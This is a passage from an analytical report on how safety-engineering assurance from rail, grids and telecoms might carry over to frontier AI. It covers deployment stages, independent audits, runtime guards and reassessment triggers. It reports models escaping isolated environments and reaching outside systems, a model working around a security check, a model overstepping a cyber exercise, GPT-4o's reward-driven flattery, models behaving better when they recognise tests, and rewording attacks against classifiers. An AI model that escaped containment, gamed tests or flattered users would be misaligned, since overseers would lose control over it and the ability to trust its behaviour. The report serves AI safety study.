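The AI Act is more permissive, because Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned and documented. CERRE counts changes that result from user interactions or environmental feedback among these, if the provider anticipated and assessed them. Mobile operators have gone further in practice. For example, the antenna controller in Malaga kept learning on a live network. Errors in controlling an antenna usually do less harm than errors in controlling a train or a grid, so these positions conflict less than they seem to.

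Online learning is most useful when conditions change faster than engineers can retrain a controller. If a storm disconnects several lines, a controller trained on last month's grid may respond badly for weeks, whereas one that learns online could start adjusting within hours. However, measurements are also least reliable during a storm, and mistakes do the most harm. A broken sensor could cause the controller to learn the wrong response. The utility can return to an earlier model only if it has saved one and knows when the learning went wrong.

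Bounds on learning can help, depending on what they limit. Limiting how far each weight may move gives weak protection, because a small change in weights can reverse a decision near a threshold. A conventional guard on the controller's actions is easier to justify, and the dispute depends largely on whether there is one. Both TR 5469 and the AI Act could allow online learning behind a guard that fully separates the model from the safety function. Without such a guard, the Act would allow it with a documented plan, whereas TR 5469 requires learning to stop.

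The provider could also let a copy of the controller learn in the background and put it into service only after it passes a test. This turns online learning into very frequent retraining and gives an assessor a fixed version to examine. But each new version is another chance for the test to pass a bad update. If one update in ten is bad and the test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, the chance that at least one bad update gets through in a year rises from 6% with monthly updates to 84% with nightly updates.

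## Frontier AI models: which assurance practices carry over

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Like the voltage controller, they change often, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next. But the voltage controller can only adjust transformers and inverters, while a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer for hours.

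### What a deployment includes

A deployment makes one version of a model available to a particular group of users, with particular tools, instructions and safeguards. Changing any of these can change the risk, even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, a model that only answers questions can't delete a company's files, but it might do so if it were connected to the company's servers.

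The first users are usually the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the main protections at each:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
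| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work, with access to source code and internal messages | Alignment (training the model to behave as its developer intends), classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and the safeguards.

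Training and internal use need assurance too. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, warned that tests before public release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves in these earlier stages. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's research models did so during an internal evaluation, getting out of its isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

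### How developers make their case

Developers largely decide for themselves whether a model is fit to deploy. Most start from a published framework that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such frameworks typically also cover when to run evaluations, when to halt development and who oversees the process. Under its own framework, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this classification required the company to strengthen its safeguards for the release.

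Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its current models is low. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four narrower claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

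This resembles the tree of goals and evidence in the safe.trAIn safety case. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The paper says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

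Illinois passed a law in July 2026, SB 315, that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first US state law to do so. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

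### Stating the operating domain

Some frontier deployments could have a limited operating domain, much as a train does. OpenAI offers some cyber-defence and life-science capabilities only to vetted specialists, so it can focus its tests on their work. A hospital that uses a model only to turn dictated notes into letters could count the errors in a sample of letters and check whether they cluster around particular accents or drug names.

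Test results mean little without a description of the test conditions. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. The rate of about one run in five is therefore not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves for ordinary customers. Likewise, a clean result with the safeguards on would be little evidence of how the model behaves for researchers who use it without them.

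The operating domain of a general chatbot is close to anything a person can type. Suppose a tester divides its use by 20 occupations, 50 languages, ten sets of tools and five task lengths. That gives 50,000 small domains, compared with 60 in the railway example. Supporting a 1% failure limit in every domain would take about 15 million tests in total, all without a failure, and somebody would have to judge every answer correctly.

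Developers therefore tend to define the domain by listing forbidden uses, which doesn't give testers a list of situations to cover. It is also hard to notice when a model is being used outside the conditions its developer tested. Sensors on a train can measure fog, but a conversation may move gradually from homework to self-harm, with no obvious point at which different evidence becomes necessary.

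### An assessor from outside

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show the value of a second opinion. In a February report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

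Reviews of the August report followed the same pattern. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) again accepted that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

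In European rail, the company proposing a significant change has to produce adequate evidence, and a weak case counts against it even if the assessor suspects that the equipment is safe. METR instead asked whether the conclusion was probably right, and relied partly on evidence from after the release. That is a sensible way to estimate risk but a much weaker test for approval, because some of the evidence exists only if the company deploys the model first.

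METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses such ties and shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it made no redactions. It did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR was free to disclose this.

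Anthropic has since begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. This access should make the reviews better informed, but it still depends on the company's permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Rail law accepts even an in-house assessor who passes its independence tests, so METR's closeness to Anthropic may matter less than the lack of such tests and of any consequence when the evidence falls short. The METR *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, at least reduces METR's dependence on one client.

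### A guard around the model

A runtime guard is attractive for frontier models because parts of it can work without anyone understanding the model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, behind several layers of isolation. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher is running. If Control Room fails, the output also stops, as a broken wire in a track circuit turns a signal red.

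On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Because a faster shutdown switch shortens only the final step, OpenAI has also automated the decision for this kind of breach, so the job stops when monitoring detects an internet connection.

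Guards that judge what a model writes are less dependable. They are usually classifiers, which are learned models too, and people deliberately look for their weaknesses. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests. If someone tries 100 different wordings and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Banning an account after several suspicious attempts would reduce this, unless the person opens new accounts. Railway obstacle detection doesn't have the same problem, because obstacles don't change in response to a detector's errors.

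A guard can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to limit chemical and biological risks. The company had not known about the gap and revised its earlier risk rating after finding it. Jurkovic and colleagues judged from examples withheld from the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A guard needs its own tests, including regular checks that it is switched on wherever the safety argument relies on it.

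### Releasing in stages and going back

Staged release transfers more easily, because software companies and mobile operators already work this way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic give some models to selected partners before a wider release. The early stages can reveal behaviour that tests missed. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that had worked around a security check during internal use. The company paused that deployment, rebuilt the safeguards and built new tests from such incidents.

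OpenAI also replays records of employees' past coding sessions to see how a new model would have behaved. This has the same limit as Ericsson's test on recorded network data, because the records don't contain the results of steps nobody took.

The main difficulty is that a deployment stage with few users may still be risky. An operator that tries a controller on ten antennas limits the possible damage to the area around them. But a model may pose more risk when a few hundred employees give it access to source code and company infrastructure than when a million people ask it for recipes. A developer should define stages by what the model can access and change, as well as by how many people use it.

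A company that hosts a model can roll its customers back to the previous version, but it can't undo an email an agent has sent or recover data someone has copied. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, other copies stay in use even after it withdraws the model from its own website.

### An update that looked harmless

Rules set in advance about which updates need a new assessment matter most when a company is in a hurry, because they settle the question before anyone wants a particular answer. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows that such rules are hard to write.

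On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering. It praised poor ideas, reinforced users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

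The update passed standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and gave more weight to the positive results. By 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night and began to restore the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

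Testing the model on a trial group didn't prevent the failure because the comparison measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery can improve that measure. Average download speed has a similar weakness, because it can stay high while service in a few cells gets worse. OpenAI later decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the numerical results were good.

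### What would have reopened the assessment?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has one of the more detailed sets of triggers for updating a risk report. Developers can use the code to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which are separate from the rules for high-risk systems. A developer that signs it gives the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include a change in the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations, serious incidents, and evidence that earlier tests were less valid than they seemed. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable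 models, it must also update the report every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets this code and California's frontier AI law, SB 53. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the triggers are a material change in capabilities or new integrations that raise the risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

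Most of these rules are newer than the GPT-4o update or applied to other companies, but they can still be tried on it:

| Rule | Trigger | Would it have caught the update before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Something materially undermines the risk explanation | Probably not, since nobody knew of the problem |
| OpenAI's framework | Material change in capabilities, or riskier integrations | Probably not |
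| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Unclear |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Only if enough earlier changes had accumulated |

The update changed the model's behaviour towards people much more than its capabilities, but most triggers for reassessment concern capabilities. North American grid rules have a similar gap, since a retrained model with the same inputs and actions may not count as a modification. A better rule might also cover the training process, for example by requiring new behavioural tests for any new reward signal. Developers would then need to know in advance which changes matter, but they could reduce that problem by running broad tests on every update and saving the full assessment for larger changes.

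Anthropic has also tried defining in advance which updates need no new argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company applied the risk report's conclusions to future models within a stated scope. This resembles a predetermined change plan.

Triggers also need consequences. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and summarises it as arguing that the change provides necessary flexibility. Flexibility has some value when nobody knows which thresholds are right. However, if crossing a threshold only leads to another report, the developer has little reason to conclude that a borderline model has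 crossed it.

### No agreed failure rate, and no definition of a safe output

Frontier developers have no counterpart to rail's numerical targets, so nobody can calculate how much testing would be enough. Anthropic, for example, rates its risks in words, and its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026.

Choosing a tolerable failure rate would be hard. Suppose a regulator allowed one seriously harmful answer in a million conversations. Three million test conversations without such an answer would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a model met this limit. But if people had a billion conversations a day, the model could give 1,000 such answers every day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers are and how many lead to injury. Many may not, just as most trains that pass a stop signal don't crash. A catastrophe that could happen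 only once has no observable rate, so regulators would have to estimate its probability from judgement and indirect evidence.

There is also no simple way to define a safe output. An interlocking can rely on "one train per section", but the same explanation of a drug's lethal dose may help a nurse prevent an accident or help somebody cause a death. For agents, even a complete list of safe actions wouldn't be enough. OpenAI points out in its July account that a sequence of steps that each look acceptable can still lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The company now monitors whole sequences, but the monitoring software must predict where a task is heading, and it can be wrong.

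Refusing to answer is the closest equivalent to a red signal, but it isn't always safe. Someone who asks how to stop heavy bleeding may be worse off without an answer. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had never started.

### Models that recognise a test

A track detector works the same way in a test as in service, but a frontier model sometimes recognises that it is being tested and may then behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic lists this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its August report and admits that it may be more common than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute replayed its incident with several models for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models misbehaved less and more often said that they were being tested. The lower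 rate of misbehaviour could mean that the models had improved or that they had become better at noticing tests.

The effect on the $3/n$ rule is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the probability that the model misbehaves when it believes a situation is real, and let $g$ be the probability that it recognises a test. Assume that it always behaves well when it does. A test then reveals misbehaviour with probability $(1-g)q$, so after $n$ clean tests a tester can claim, with 95% confidence, only that

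$$q < \frac{3}{n(1-g)}.$$

If the model recognises none of 3,000 clean tests as tests, $q$ is below 0.1%. This upper limit rises to 1% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and to 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean tests can support a claim about $q$. The tester doesn't know $g$, the share of tests recognised, either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

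Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The EU later added on-road emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers had written the detection deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code, but training can produce such a rule in a frontier model without anyone writing it.

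The equivalent of a road test is evidence from real use. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study comparing how agents behave in safety evaluations and in production. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) treated weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence in the model's favour. Such evidence helps with common misbehaviour but gives little information about rare, high-stakes situations that haven't yet arisen in service. Testers can stage these situations, but the model may suspect that it is being tested.

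### The dispute over borrowing from safety engineering

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues for copying the risk management practices of aviation and nuclear power. It proposes that developers set measurable limits for both risks and safeguards, and do most of the risk management work before the final training run. Doing this early helps because a company that has just spent heavily on training a model will find it harder to conclude that it shouldn't use it. Setting limits beforehand would also expose disagreements about tolerable risk that words such as "low" can hide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from Oxford, also considers traditional risk management useful but examines the problems in applying it.

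Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature given the state of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Companies also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that others can learn to judge it, but isn't against outside review.

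Safety cases have failed in established industries as well. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the Nimrod was safe. An AI company that writes a safety case for a model it already wants to release faces the same temptation to assume the model is safe.

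Cotra's objection is strongest against borrowed terms that suggest more certainty than the methods can provide. It is much weaker against isolation, incident reports and rollback, which are useful even if nobody can calculate the remaining risk. Anthropic shows some of the evidence to evaluators instead of publishing it because it could help attackers or competitors. But this prevents outsiders from learning from it, and the rail and power industries built their standards partly on public accident investigations.

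Cotra's worry applies to the White House timetable, under which the six companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor hired in December can describe what a company does and check whether it keeps its own promises, but can't yet certify that its controls meet those standards.
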